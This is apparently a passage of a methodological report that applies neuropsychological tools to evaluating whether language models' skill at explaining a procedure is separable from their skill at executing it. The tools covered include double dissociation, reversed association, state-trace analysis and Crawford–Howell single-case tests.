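Plaut (1995), in *Double Dissociation Without Modularity*, made a similar case with a neural network that reads words. Some brain-damaged patients have more trouble reading abstract words, and others have more trouble with concrete ones. Bullinaria (2005), in *Connectionist Neuropsychology*, describes one patient who read 55 per cent of abstract words and 36 per cent of concrete words, and another who read 13 and 67 per cent. The obvious explanation for this crossover is that the brain handles the two kinds of word separately.

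Plaut's network produced a double dissociation between abstract and concrete words without having a separate mechanism for each. It first turned the letters of a word into a rough version of its meaning, then refined that through a loop of "clean-up" connections. Every word used both stages. According to Davies, removing 20 per cent of the connections in the first stage severely impaired the reading of abstract words and largely spared concrete ones, while removing 70 per cent of the clean-up connections impaired the reading of concrete words more. Concrete words had more features in their meanings, so the network had learned to rely more on the clean-up loop for them.

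Bullinaria considers this mainly a disagreement about the word "module". The double dissociation correctly showed that the two stages contributed differently to the two kinds of word, but it would be a mistake to call the first stage the abstract-word module. Similarly, a lesion that mainly lowers a model's explaining score might have damaged something that both tasks use but explaining relies on more.

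Very small networks can produce double dissociations for a less interesting reason. In *Double Dissociation in Artificial Neural Networks*, Bullinaria and Chater (1993) trained a network to copy eight binary digits, but to flip the last three if the first four were all the same. This exception applied to 32 of the 256 possible inputs. The network had 16 hidden units between its input and output.

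| Damage | Errors on the main rule | Errors on the exceptions |
|---|---|---|
| One hidden unit removed | 0.9% | 50.0% |
| A different hidden unit removed | 50.0% | 25.0% |
| One connection removed | 0.4% | 50.0% |
| A different connection removed | 41.5% | 0.0% |

The network had only about twice as many hidden units as it needed, so a single unit or connection could make a large difference without having an identifiable function. In 1995 the same two researchers reported that these double dissociations disappeared as networks grew. Larger networks lost the exceptions first, which is only a single dissociation. Bullinaria recommends using tens or hundreds of times the minimum number of hidden units to avoid the problem.

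The same problem could occur in language models, even though they are vastly larger than any of these networks. Disturbing the few units with very large activations that Hanna and colleagues warned about could have the same erratic effects as removing one of sixteen units from a small network.

A larger network can also show a double dissociation without having two separate mechanisms. Bullinaria later obtained a crossover in a network with 100 hidden units, where no unit dominated, by training it on irregular items about 30 times as often as on regular ones. The extra training made up for irregular items being harder to learn. Mild damage mostly harmed the regular items, and heavier damage mostly harmed the irregular ones. Because the rates differed between removing units and removing connections, carefully chosen amounts of each produced the crossover.

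Explaining and executing might differ roughly as they do in long division, where the textbook account is a particular text that a model has seen many times, while each problem is rare but follows the same rule as the others.

### Inference to the best explanation

Davies accepts these counterexamples but thinks they refute only the claim that a double dissociation logically entails separate mechanisms. Researchers never needed that claim, because scientific evidence doesn't entail the theory it supports. Davies observes that critics question what double dissociations prove but don't question reaction times in the same way. Following the psychologist Max Coltheart, Davies argues that a double dissociation supports separate mechanisms if they are the best explanation of it, and that the inference always worked this way. Bullinaria and Chater took much the same view in 1993, treating double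 dissociations like any other data.

How good an explanation is depends on its rivals. When psychologists drew theories as boxes joined by arrows, only a diagram with a separate box for each task could explain a double dissociation, so that explanation had almost no rivals. Networks like Plaut's provided serious ones.

Two different theories of reading can explain the same double dissociation. People with *surface dyslexia* can read regular and made-up words but mispronounce exceptions, for example by rhyming "pint" with "mint". People with *phonological dyslexia* can read real words but not made-up ones. In Coltheart's theory, one route looks words up and another applies rules for turning letters into sounds, so damage to the first causes surface dyslexia and damage to the second causes phonological dyslexia. In a rival theory, one route goes from spelling to sound directly and another goes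 through meaning. The direct route handles made-up words and many exceptions, so neither route is only for exceptions, but damage to this system can also produce both disorders.

Researchers couldn't use the double dissociation to choose between these theories, so they turned to other evidence. Some patients lose much of their knowledge of what words mean but still read exception words correctly. Defenders of the rival theory say that these patients relied less on meaning before they became ill. Coltheart calls this circular, because nobody knows how the patients read before. An evaluator with a copy of the undamaged model could test how it did the task before the damage.

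Davies uses Bayes' theorem to express how far a double dissociation should change someone's mind:

odds after the evidence = odds before × P(evidence | two mechanisms) / P(evidence | one mechanism)

Counterexamples in which one mechanism produces a double dissociation weaken the evidence for two mechanisms but still leave some. Suppose an evaluator thinks that one mechanism is four times as likely as two, and that a crossover would appear in 30 per cent of evaluations if there were two mechanisms and 5 per cent if there were one. Finding a crossover then multiplies the odds of two mechanisms by 6, from 1:4 to 6:4, so their probability rises from 20 to 60 per cent. If somebody then shows that systems with one mechanism produce crossovers 15 per cent of the time, the same finding only doubles the odds, and the probability is 33 per cent.

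The probability that a single mechanism would produce a crossover is often the hardest number to estimate. It also depends on how many models or lesions the evaluator examined, because apparent double dissociations can just be the extremes of a bell curve, as *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much* argues.

### One ability and two starting points

Dunn and Kirsner (1988) pointed out in *Discovering Functionally Independent Mental Processes* that a single process can mimic both a single and a double dissociation. This problem applies whatever the details of the network. A shortage of a shared resource can produce the effect, and so can an improvement. In the invented example below, two interventions each raise the same general ability, but one starts from a weak model and the other from a stronger one.

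| | Ability | Explaining | Executing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weak model, before intervention 1 | 1 | 40 | 5 |
| Weak model, after intervention 1 | 2 | 90 | 5 |
| Stronger model, before intervention 2 | 3 | 92 | 5 |
| Stronger model, after intervention 2 | 4 | 92 | 80 |

The first intervention adds 50 points to explaining and nothing to executing, while the second adds 75 points to executing and nothing to explaining. Explaining is the easier test, and its score reaches the ceiling before the executing score leaves the floor, so each intervention, taken separately, looks like a selective effect on a different ability. When executing is plotted against explaining, all four points lie on one curve, which runs flat to the right and then rises steeply. No model in the table beats another on one test while losing to it on the other.

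An evaluator can avoid this problem by applying each intervention to a separate copy of the same model. Suppose the original model scores 60 on explaining and 40 on executing. If the first intervention produces scores of 90 and 40, and the second produces 60 and 80, the two altered copies form a crossover.

A single variable can still produce a crossover if it helps one task and harms the other, as extra reasoning might. Davies describes simulations from 2005 in which Christopher Kello and colleagues varied how strongly a reading network's hidden units responded to their input. At low settings the network did better on new items than on exceptions, and at high settings it did better on exceptions. Similarly, a language model's tendency to write at length could make its explanations more complete but give it more chances to make a calculation error. Three models that score 90, 65 and 40 on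 explaining and 40, 65 and 90 on executing might differ only in that tendency.

Dunn and Kirsner also object that the usual reasoning assumes each variable affects only one process, which few psychologists still believed. The assumption is no safer for lesions in language models.

### Reversed association

To avoid both problems, Dunn and Kirsner proposed looking for a *reversed association*, in which two scores rise together across some conditions and move in opposite directions across others. Finding one requires at least three conditions, such as three models or three versions of one model.

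| Condition | Explaining | Executing |
|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 30 |
| B | 70 | 60 |
| C | 80 | 40 |

From A to B, both scores go up. From B to C, explaining goes up and executing goes down. No *monotonic* curve (one that always rises or always falls) fits all three points, because a rising curve can't pass through B and C, and a falling curve can't pass through A and B. The three points therefore exclude both a single ability that improves both scores and a single trade-off that improves one at the expense of the other. B and C alone are a crossover, which excludes only the single ability.

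The differences have to be real, though. If each test has 200 questions and each condition has its own sample of questions, the standard error of the difference between two proportions *p* and *q* is

√(*p*(1 − *p*)/200 + *q*(1 − *q*)/200).

| Comparison | Explaining: difference (standard error) | Executing: difference (standard error) |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | +20 (4.8) | +30 (4.7) |
| B to C | +10 (4.3) | −20 (4.9) |

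Three of the differences are at least four times their standard errors. The weakest is the 10-point rise in explaining from B to C, which has a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 2 to 18 points. If the true difference is 10 points, a repeat with the same number of questions would give a statistically significant result only about 64 per cent of the time. Using 800 questions per test would halve the standard errors.

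Bhaskar and colleagues' comparison of models on chess seems to show a reversed association. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat the small model C1-4B on both playing strength and conceptual coherence, while QUEEN played better than Gemini but explained less coherently. (I leave out GPT-5.6-Sol because it was also the judge.) If the judge's scores are reliable, neither general competence at chess nor a simple trade-off between playing and explaining can account for all three results.

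It doesn't follow that the models have two independent mechanisms. Kadlec and van Rooij, in *Beyond Existence*, found a gap in Dunn and Kirsner's reasoning, which they illustrate with two processes that are linked but have opposite effects. Let *p* be the strength of one process, and let the other always equal −*p*². If explaining depends only on the first process and executing on the sum of the two, the scores follow

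explaining = *p*, executing = *p* − *p*².

As *p* goes from 0 to 0.5, both scores rise. Beyond 0.5, the explaining score keeps rising but the executing score falls, so the result is a reversed association even though *p* alone determines both scores. A similar pattern could appear as a model reasons for longer. The extra reasoning might help it plan a calculation but also give it more text in which to lose its place, and the harm might eventually outweigh the benefit.

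### The state-trace plot

With more than a few conditions, a graph is easier to use. In 1979 Donald Bamber introduced *state-trace analysis*, which plots one task's score against the other's, with one point per condition. An evaluator might put explaining on the horizontal axis and executing on the vertical axis, with a point for every model, or for every combination of training stage and token budget. The variable that changed between conditions doesn't appear on either axis. The evaluator then checks whether the points lie on a single curve.

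They rarely lie on one exactly, because every score contains some error. Stephens, Matzke and Hayes (2019), in *Disappearing dissociations in experimental psychology*, used a test that allows for this error. It first finds the rising arrangement of points closest to the observed scores. For A, B and C above, this means leaving the executing scores unchanged and moving both B and C to an explaining score of about 76, so that one is directly above the other. The test then measures how far the points had to move, giving more weight to scores with less error.

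Next, a computer simulates thousands of experiments in which the adjusted scores are the true ones and results differ from them only by chance. It fits each one in the same way and counts how many fit at least as badly as the real data. For A, B and C, with 200 questions per test, about 1 in 100 simulations would fit that badly, so a single rising curve would be an unlikely explanation. With 100 questions, about 1 in 20 would.

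This test is stricter than the usual analysis, in which researchers check whether an intervention changes one score by more points than the other. Loftus showed that such a difference can depend entirely on the scale of the scores. Stretching or compressing either axis of a state-trace plot doesn't change the order of the points, so it can't turn a rising curve into a falling one.

### Dissociations that disappeared

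Stephens and colleagues applied the test to experiments that supporters of two-process theories had cited as evidence. In one of these, from 2005, people judged whether arguments were logically valid. When they had to answer quickly, their answers depended less on validity and more on how believable the conclusion was. The experimenters inferred that people have a fast, intuitive way of reasoning and a slow, logical one. But Stephens and colleagues plotted how often people accepted each of four kinds of argument with and without time pressure, one against the other. The points lay very close to one rising curve, so a single variable, such as how strong an argument seems, could explain the results.

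The other set of studies, which is closer to explaining and executing, concerned two ways of learning to sort pictures into categories. In rule-based tasks, people can easily state the rule, for example that wide bars belong in category A. In information-integration tasks, they have to combine two features, such as the width and angle of the bars, in a way that is hard to put into words. According to one theory, people learn the first kind of task with an explicit system and the second with a procedural one.

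| Experiments | Datasets | Datasets that a single rising curve could not fit |
|---|---|---|
| Reasoning, assuming answers varied little between people | 16 | 6 |
| Reasoning, assuming they varied more | 16 | 0 |
| Category learning | 63 | 10 |

Most of the reasoning papers hadn't reported how much people's answers varied, so Stephens and colleagues had to assume a figure, and their result depended on it. The category-learning results are firmer because most of those papers did report the variation. They include 13 datasets from experiments that a review had listed as affecting the two kinds of learning differently, often in opposite ways. Only one of the 13 clearly departed from a single curve. In that experiment, telling people that a bonus for themselves and a partner depended on their performance made them worse at the rule-based task and better at the other.

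With 63 tests at the usual 5 per cent threshold, chance alone would produce about three departures, so some of the ten may be flukes. But many of the experiments had few conditions and weren't designed for this analysis, so they could easily have missed a second variable. Stephens and colleagues acknowledge that a good fit to one curve doesn't prove there is only one process. Two processes that happened to change together in these experiments would fit just as well.

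Ashby and Bamber (2022) object more strongly in *State trace analysis*, and Bamber invented the method. They prove that scores fit a single rising curve if and only if they contain no crossover. A rising curve is compatible with any number of single dissociations, which almost all of the category-learning experiments had set out to find, so it is misleading to say that the dissociations disappeared. The differences are still in the data, but the reanalysis removed one reason for thinking that they required two processes. The two-system theory had also predicted many of these differences in advance, which I think should count somewhat in its favor in an inference to the best explanation.

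### Counting variables is not counting mechanisms

Ashby and Bamber also show that a single variable can produce a curve that rises and then falls. In the category-learning experiments, the variable could be the share of attention a person gives to the width of the bars. In a task where only width matters, more attention to it always helps. In a task where width and angle matter equally, accuracy is highest when attention is divided equally, and falls as attention shifts further towards width. Plotting the score on the second task against the score on the first gives a single curve that rises and then falls. A test that accepts only rising curves as evidence of one variable would wrongly indicate two.

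The points A, B and C could lie on a bent curve like this. Three points are too few to tell whether they do, but testing more conditions might help. If one variable is responsible, changing it in small steps should fill in the curve between the points. If two variables can change independently, other combinations of them should produce points away from the curve, and with enough combinations the points should cover an area.

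Even then, the analysis counts only how many quantities vary between conditions, not the number of processes. Ashby and Bamber illustrate the difference with a cannonball. Its maximum height, time in the air and distance travelled depend on two numbers, the speed and angle at which it leaves the cannon. One person might count one process, because Newton's laws explain the whole flight. Another might count two, one that sets the speed and one that sets the direction. A third might also count two, but choose vertical motion, which gravity affects, and horizontal motion, which it doesn't. All three agree on the data, so the data can't show which of them is right.

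For a more formal version, Ashby and Bamber define a single system as one in which changing any internal quantity changes performance on both tasks or on neither. They then prove that a single system can reproduce any plot that multiple systems produce, and the reverse, unless the plot contains exactly horizontal or vertical stretches. The construction is simple. Call the sum of the two scores *s* and the explaining score minus the executing score *d*. Then

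explaining = (*s* + *d*)/2, executing = (*s* − *d*)/2.

In the first table of this report, model D scored 90 and 40, and model E scored 40 and 90. Both have *s* = 130, while *d* is 50 for D and −50 for E. Changing either *s* or *d* always changes both scores, so by this definition the two models could be the same system with different settings. One might call *s* general competence and *d* a leaning towards words. This account may be artificial for a particular pair of models, but a state-trace plot can't rule it out.

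The exception for flat stretches has limited use. A flat stretch means that a change affected the explaining score but had no effect at all on the executing score. Distinguishing no effect from a tiny one takes a great many questions, and a test at its floor produces a flat stretch whatever the system is like, as with the weak model above.

A network simulation in *State-trace analysis* (Yeates, Wills and colleagues, 2014) adds to the doubts. The simulation varied only the learning rate of a simple recurrent network, a small network that uses its own previous state as part of its input. The plots contained more than one curve, although most researchers would call this network a single system. A simpler network with one layer produced a single curve. The difference may arise because the learning rate affects many weights, which can vary in more ways than one number can express. An evaluator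 who changes a single training setting in a language model might also get more than one curve from a single system.

### Which conclusion does an evaluator need?

Someone choosing a model to do calculations needs to know whether a good explaining score predicts good executing, but doesn't need to know how many mechanisms the model contains. Explaining can be a poor predictor even when there is only one mechanism. In the example with two starting points, every score depends on a single ability, yet models that score 90 to 92 on explaining range from 5 to 80 on executing. The explaining score predicts executing poorly there because it has reached its ceiling.

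Two mechanisms can also exist without producing a double dissociation. Explaining and executing might depend on entirely separate mechanisms that ordinary training always strengthens together. A model's explaining score would then predict its executing score well, at least until somebody trained a model in an unusual way.

The chess results suggest how this could look in practice. The five models that Bhaskar and colleagues compared form ten pairs. In six of them, the model with the more coherent explanations was also the stronger player, which is little better than chance. Without QUEEN, which was built around a specialised chess engine, the figure is five out of six. Explanations were therefore a fair guide to playing strength among the other four models, and a bad one for QUEEN. Five models are far too few for a general estimate, but the calculation is easy to repeat with more.

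A reliable crossover shows that one score can't always replace the other. Anyone who picked model D over model E because it explains better would get the worse executor, however many mechanisms were responsible. This conclusion depends on fair tests and enough questions, but not on a theory of how the models work.

A developer who hopes to improve a model's calculations by training it on explanations needs to know more. A researcher who wants to remove one ability and keep the other does too. A double dissociation gives them a reason to go on to the training, lesion and circuit experiments described earlier.

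## What can be concluded from a single model?

Much of the early evidence on memory came from one man, H.M., and an evaluator may likewise have just one model that explains long division well but executes it badly. Drawing a conclusion about a whole kind of system from one patient or one model is called a *single-case inference*. Neuropsychologists argued for years about when such inferences are valid, and the dispute centered on assumptions that are easier to check in language models than in people.

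### The case for single patients

In *Theoretical and Methodological Considerations in Aphasia Research and Practice*, Caramazza (1986) argued that only studies of single patients allow valid inferences about normal language. Patients with the same diagnosis may have damage to different parts of the system, and researchers can't tell which patients are alike until they have tested each one in detail. A group average may therefore not describe any patient in the group. For example, averaging models D and E in the first table of this report gives 65 on both tests, which hides the crossover.

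*Neuroplasticity and the logic of cognitive neuropsychology*, by Fischer-Baum and Campana, sets out the assumptions researchers need to draw conclusions about the normal mind from one patient. The mind must consist of distinct working parts, and local brain damage must be able to impair one part while sparing others. All normal people must have roughly the same arrangement of parts (*universality*). Damage may remove or weaken parts but must not add new ones (*transparency*). If all this is true, a patient's mind is a normal mind with some parts missing or weakened, so one patient can provide evidence about everyone.

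Kosslyn and Intriligator (1992), in *Is Cognitive Neuropsychology Plausible?*, called the transparency assumption "patently false". They described RV, a man with damage to the left frontal lobe, who compared patterns of filled cells in a grid. Unlike other people, he took longer as the patterns became more complex, but this effect disappeared when the researchers removed the grid lines. Kosslyn and Intriligator suggest that the damage had slowed his usual way of recognising shapes, so he fell back on an intact system for judging locations, which is normally too slow to affect the result. His scores would then reflect this substitute system as well as the damage. Losing some ability to see lines and corners would not explain his results, because removing the grid should then also have made him faster overall, and it didn't.

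Fischer-Baum and Campana reply that damage can change the brain without changing the kind of processing it does. After a stroke, a function may move to another region, or the patient may rely more on a weak route that everyone has. Only a new kind of processing would invalidate the inference, and they know of no evidence that damage produces one. If the explanation is right, RV's reliance on locations is an example of using an existing route.

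Robertson et al. (1993), in *Cognitive Neuropsychology Is More Than Single-Case Studies*, argued that group designs are the best way to study whether the mind has separate parts. A group can at least show whether a pattern recurs. A single striking patient may have been unusual before the injury, and *Rise and fall of modular orthodoxy* says the standard reasoning ignores this possibility. Zurif, Gardner and Brownell (1989), in *The case against the case against group studies*, thought it unprofitable to choose between groups and single cases, and asked instead how researchers should form abstractions that are useful to a theory.

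### What patterns of loss can identify

Glymour (1994), in *On the Methods of Cognitive Neuropsychology*, asked what any method could discover, given a set of assumptions. Glymour models the mind as a diagram of units joined by arrows, with stimuli entering at one end and responses leaving at the other. He assumes that all normal people have the same diagram, that damage deletes units or arrows, that a person has an ability only if every pathway it needs is intact, and that every possible combination of damage eventually appears in some patient.

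Suppose there are two inputs, heard and written words, and two outputs, speaking and writing. That gives four abilities: repeating a heard word, writing it down, reading a written word aloud and copying it. If all four depend on one shared unit, a patient who can repeat heard words and copy written ones must have an intact unit, as well as both inputs and both outputs, and so must be able to do all four. A patient who has lost only one of these abilities rules out this design and favours one with more separate pathways.

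After each patient, a researcher can choose the design that allows every pattern of loss seen so far and as few others as possible. In Glymour's simplest example, with six candidate designs, this method eventually settles on the right one. The researcher never knows when that has happened, because the next patient might show a new pattern. Some designs also can't be told apart however many patients are studied, such as two that differ only in an extra junction where pathways to the same output merge.

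On these assumptions, Glymour thinks Caramazza was essentially right, because the evidence is the set of patterns that individuals show, and a group average loses them. But this result depends on damage being all or nothing. If mild damage to the shared unit can abolish only the most demanding of the four abilities, finding a patient who has lost only one ability no longer rules out the shared unit. Two tasks that use the same two units can even doubly dissociate, as they did in Plaut's network. Glymour calls identifying the parts from patterns of loss "hopeless" in this situation, unless researchers have good independent evidence of how demanding each task is. Evaluators of language models can get some of that evidence by varying token budgets and task lengths.

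### Which assumptions hold for models?

The answer depends on whether the evaluator is comparing altered copies of one model or models from different developers.

| Assumption | Copies of one model with parts disabled | Models from different developers |
|---|---|---|
| All subjects began with the same system | True by construction | Usually false |
| Damage removes parts and adds none | True if nobody retrains the copy | Not applicable, since neither model is a damaged version of the other |
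| Every combination of damage turns up eventually | Evaluators can create as many as they can afford | Only what developers happened to train |

Universality and transparency hold better for disabled copies of a model than they could for patients. The remaining parts may behave oddly on unfamiliar input, but their weights are unchanged. The conclusion therefore applies to the original model and may not extend to others.

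Different models are more like people who grew up differently than like patients with brain damage. *Commentary on Thomas* describes simulations in which researchers impaired a network at the start of training instead of afterwards. They trained one simple network on both regular and exceptional past tenses, and different early impairments affected how well it learned each kind of verb. Two language models with opposite strengths might likewise have learned different things with the same kind of mechanism.

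### Extreme cases

In *Why Double Dissociations Don't Mean Much*, Patrick Juola and Kim Plunkett damaged 1,065 copies of a network that had learned to produce English plurals and past tenses using a single mechanism. They removed a random 3 per cent of the connections from each copy, so the damage was always equally severe. They then scored each copy as a percentage of the undamaged network's performance.

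Most lesions did moderate harm, while a few did very little and a few did a great deal. The effects on different kinds of word were only partly correlated, so some copies did well on irregular nouns and badly on regular verbs, and others did the reverse. Someone who saw only one copy from each extreme would see a convincing double dissociation. Juola and Plunkett suspect that something similar happens in hospitals, where most head injuries produce no interesting pattern and journals report the patients whose injuries do.

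Small tests make this worse. The undamaged network got only 20 irregular nouns right, so each mistake on those nouns lowered a copy's score by 5 points. A mistake on one of the 824 regular verbs lowered the score for those verbs by only about 0.1 points.

An evaluator who tries hundreds of lesions, prompts or fine-tuned copies and reports the two most lopsided results will probably find a double dissociation. The remedy is to report all of the results. Juola and Plunkett point out that network researchers can repeat a lesion enough times to describe its effects with averages and spreads, which no neurologist can do.

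### How unusual is the gap?

Even one extreme case needs a standard of comparison. Bates, Appelbaum and colleagues (2003) use two suspects, Fred and Charlie, to explain why in *Quantifying Dissociations in Neuropsychological Research*. The police know only that the culprit is "very unusual", and they have each man's scores on two scales. Charlie is far from average on both, and Fred is fairly close to average on both. If the scales are unrelated, Charlie is the more unusual man. But if the correlation between them is 0.9, people with one extreme score usually have the other too, so Charlie is ordinary, while hardly anybody has Fred's combination of scores.

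Bates and colleagues then counted mismatches in a group of 157 patients at a hospital in Rome. The patients' scores for naming objects and naming actions had a correlation of 0.84. If the two abilities had been unrelated, about 79 patients would have been above average on one and below average on the other, but only 20 were. The researchers also looked for patients who scored at least one standard deviation above average on one test and at least one below on the other. They expected nine or ten and found none.

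Two tests for *neglect*, a tendency to ignore one side of space, had a lower correlation of 0.60, and 39 of 146 patients were above average on one and below average on the other. So two tests designed to detect the same disorder produced more mismatches than tests of two abilities that researchers expected to be separable. A low correlation can also mean that one of the tests is unreliable and that many of the mismatches are therefore noise.

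The reference group matters too. Healthy people would have scored too close to the ceiling for a useful correlation, so Bates and colleagues used patients at risk of the disorder.

### Testing one model against twelve

Suppose an evaluator has given both tests to 12 reference models. They average 80 on explaining, with a standard deviation of 8, and 60 on executing, with a standard deviation of 15. Another model scores 85 on explaining and 35 on executing. The evaluator wants to know whether this model is unusually bad at executing and whether the gap between its scores is unusual.

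John Crawford and David Howell published a test for the first of these questions in 1998, and Ferreira-Correia, Anderson and colleagues (2020), in *Single case-control design for the study of the neuropsychological deficits and dissociations*, describe its use with a single patient. It treats the case as a sample of one and asks whether its score could come from the same population as the reference scores:

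*t* = (*x* − *m*) / (*s* × √((*n* + 1)/*n*)),

where *x* is the case's score, and *m* and *s* are the mean and standard deviation of the *n* reference scores. For executing, *t* is (35 − 60) / (15 × √(13/12)), or −1.60. With 11 degrees of freedom (one fewer than the number of reference models), about 7 per cent of comparable models would score this low or lower.

An ordinary *z*-score would be −25/15, or −1.67, which corresponds to just under 5 per cent. It makes the model look more abnormal because it treats the mean and standard deviation of 12 models as exact. *A taste for words and sounds*, a study of one woman's synaesthesia, uses the Crawford and Howell test for this reason and warns of the problem in samples under 50. With these 12 models, an executing score would have to be below 32 to count as a deficit at the 5 per cent level.

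To test the gap, the evaluator first puts the scores on a common scale. The model is 5/8, or 0.625, standard deviations above average on explaining and 1.667 below average on executing, so the gap is 2.29. If *r* is the correlation between the two tests across the reference models, a simple version of the difference test is

*t* ≈ gap / √((2 − 2*r*) × (*n* + 1)/*n*).

When *r* is 0.8, the denominator is √(0.4 × 13/12), or 0.66, and the statistic is about 3.5. When *r* is 0.2, the denominator is 1.32 and the statistic is about 1.7. Whether the same two scores are very unusual or fairly ordinary can depend on *r*.

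This version is approximate because it divides each score by its own estimated standard deviation and treats the difference between the results as following a *t*-distribution. The difference only approximately follows that distribution, and in small samples the simple test finds too many differences. Crawford and Paul Garthwaite corrected for this in 2005 with the Revised Standardized Difference Test. It needs only the case's two scores and the reference group's size, means, standard deviations and correlation, as *Preserved Tool Knowledge in the Context of Impaired Action Knowledge* explains. The table gives two-sided *p*-values, the probability of a gap at least this large in either direction if the model came from the same population as the others.

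| Correlation | Simple statistic | *p* | Revised statistic | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 | 0.005 | 3.1 | 0.01 |
| 0.2 | 1.7 | 0.11 | 1.6 | 0.13 |

For a dissociation, Crawford and Garthwaite require both an abnormal score on one task and an abnormal gap between the scores on the two tasks. Older criteria required one score outside the normal range and one inside it, which can happen even when the scores are nearly equal, if they fall just either side of the cutoff. *Evaluation of criteria for classical dissociations in single case* reports simulations in which the older criteria often classified cases drawn from the healthy population as dissociations, while the revised criteria seldom did. *On the Relation between Face and Object Recognition in Developmental Prosopagnosia* applied the revised criteria to people with lifelong difficulty in recognising faces. It concluded that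 there was no dissociation, even though two of them scored in the normal range on several tests with objects.

The example model would fail too, even with a correlation of 0.8. Its gap is abnormal, but its executing score of 35 narrowly misses the threshold for a deficit. Like Fred, it has an unusual combination of scores, and the evaluator could report that without claiming that it is abnormally bad at executing.

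All these tests assume that the reference scores roughly follow a bell curve. *Testing for a deficit in single-case studies*, by Crawford, Garthwaite and colleagues, examines what happens when they don't. Scores bunched near the maximum are an obvious violation to avoid.

### How strongly do models' scores correlate?

Nobody seems to have published the correlation between explaining and executing the same procedures across a large group of recent models. The tables in two studies described above allow a rough calculation, but the estimates are unstable.

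In the potemkin study, seven models used concepts in three ways: classifying, generating and editing. Across the models, the correlation between error rates is 0.83 for classifying and generating, 0.73 for generating and editing, and only 0.28 for classifying and editing. The last figure is low because of one model, DeepSeek-R1, which made the fewest errors in classifying and tied for the most in editing. Without it, the correlation is 0.87. An evaluator checking whether DeepSeek-R1 was unusual would have to leave it out of the reference group, because including it would make its profile look normal.

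The chess comparison by Bhaskar and colleagues is closer to explaining and executing. Across its five models, playing strength and the coherence of explanations correlate at 0.64. This depends almost entirely on C1-4B, a small model that ranked last on both measures. Among the other four, the correlation is −0.42. A reference group that mixes very weak and very strong models will usually show a high correlation because the strong models do better on both measures. A gap between the two then looks rarer than it would among models of similar strength.

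Twelve models are also too few to settle the question. If they are independent and show a correlation of 0.8, the 95 per cent confidence interval for that correlation runs from about 0.42 to 0.94. With a correlation of 0.42, the simple statistic for the example model would be about 2.0, which is not significant.

### Related models and repeated runs

The 12 reference models are probably not independent. Developers build new models from old ones, train small models on the answers of large ones, and use much of the same web text. If the 12 are three nearly identical versions of each of four models, the evaluator has something closer to four subjects. With four reference models and the same means, standard deviations and correlation (0.8), the revised statistic falls from 3.1 to 2.1 and the *p*-value rises from 0.01 to 0.12. It is safer to use one model from each family and to repeat the analysis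 with different choices to see whether the result changes.

Running each of the 12 models ten times gives a more precise score for each model but no information about how much models differ from one another, so there are still 12 subjects, not 120. If the evaluator entered all 120 runs as separate subjects with the same averages and spreads, the *p*-value would fall from 0.01 to about 0.0005 without justification.

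Searching many models also produces chance findings. An evaluator who compares 40 models on ten procedures has 400 gaps. If none of the models is truly unusual, about 20 gaps will still pass a 5 per cent test, roughly half of them in each direction, and the evaluator could easily assemble a double dissociation from those. One correction is to divide the threshold by the number of comparisons. *Frontotemporal lobar degeneration and social behaviour*, which tested 19 patients individually, required *p* below 0.0026 instead of 0.05. The example model's *p*-value of 0.01 would not pass that threshold if the model were the most lopsided of 19 candidates.

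The evaluator can also pick out the odd model with one set of questions and test it again with another. A gap that came from which questions happened to be chosen should mostly disappear, just as chance mismatches in the four-cell table should not recur. A gap that survives is a real property of that model, but it may still be only an extreme case of the ordinary variation between models, as in Juola and Plunkett's network, where the imbalance in every lopsided copy was real.

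### What one model can prove

One case is enough to refute a claim that something never happens. Nickels, Howard and Best (2012), in *On the use of Different Methodologies in Cognitive Neuropsychology*, give the example of people who can no longer read made-up words aloud after brain damage. These people usually also have trouble manipulating speech sounds, such as picking out the first sound of a spoken word, and the two impairments tend to be severe in the same patients. Some researchers concluded that the trouble with sounds causes the reading problem. But a man known as H.B. was as bad with sounds as many of these patients, yet he read made-up words with normal speed and accuracy. A severe impairment with sounds therefore doesn't necessarily cause the reading problem, however strongly the two are correlated in other patients.

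The earlier studies could hardly have found a case like H.B., because they had selected people who read made-up words badly. The potemkin study's failure rates have a similar limitation.

A single model that reliably executes a procedure but can't state any correct method for it would refute the claim that executing requires the ability to explain. The evaluator wouldn't need a reference group or a correlation, because the claim allows no exceptions. The result would have to be reliable, though. Nickels and colleagues warn that a patient may seem to dissociate because of a bad day or an alternative strategy. Similarly, a model might have memorised the answers, or might explain the method well in code but poorly in words. Results from hundreds of new problems, with several ways of asking for an explanation, would be much better evidence than a few striking transcripts.

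A single model can't show how common the combination is, particularly if the evaluator noticed it because it was odd. QUEEN's profile, for example, can't be generalised to ordinary language models, which have no chess engine attached. Failing to find a profile in a few models is also weak evidence that it is rare. If none of 12 independent models has it, up to 22 per cent of all such models could still have it, at 95 per cent confidence. One model also can't show whether explaining and executing usually rise together, because one model at one setting is a single point on a state-trace plot, and curves of any shape can pass through one point.

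A result may also not hold for the next version of a model. Researchers could return to H.M. with better tests for decades, but developers replace models within months, and a new version may differ in its training data, its size and how it reasons before answering. For example, Claude Sonnet 4's mistake with decimals did not appear in the later polls of newer Claude models. Evaluators who keep the old weights can continue studying the old model, but they have to run both tests again before making a claim about the new one.

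## How would a complete evaluation be run?

No published evaluation appears to have tested explaining and executing with the full design, which includes matched tests, several budgets, two opposing interventions and random controls. The evaluation described here is therefore a proposal that combines parts different teams have already used.

### The closest published studies

*HERO'S JOURNEY* (Zheng, Misra and colleagues, 2026) came closest to a complete evaluation. Six models played text adventures with invented rules. In one, the hero must defeat a guardian with a weapon that depends on the guardian's class and role. If rangers require a colossal weapon and berserkers a grey one, only a colossal grey weapon will defeat a guardian who is both. The models were shown only records of earlier adventures, which together contained enough information to work out the rule.

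Each model took two tests. In the explaining test, it described the rule, and another model graded the description from 0 to 2. In the executing test, it played the game. If trying every option would take *n* attempts and the model succeeded on attempt *t*, it scored (*n*/*t* − 1) / (*n* − 1). With ten options, a model scored 1 if it succeeded on the first attempt, 0.44 on the second, and 0 on the tenth.

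Across the six models and eight kinds of task, the two scores correlated at 0.54, but some models that could barely state any part of a rule still played fairly well. A model could also succeed by copying something that worked in the records, so this result resembles the missing half of the double dissociation but doesn't establish it. On one task, two models' success followed the odds of guessing right among the items in the records, not how much of the rule the records revealed. Zheng and colleagues did not try to impair or improve one ability selectively, and their two scores have no common unit.

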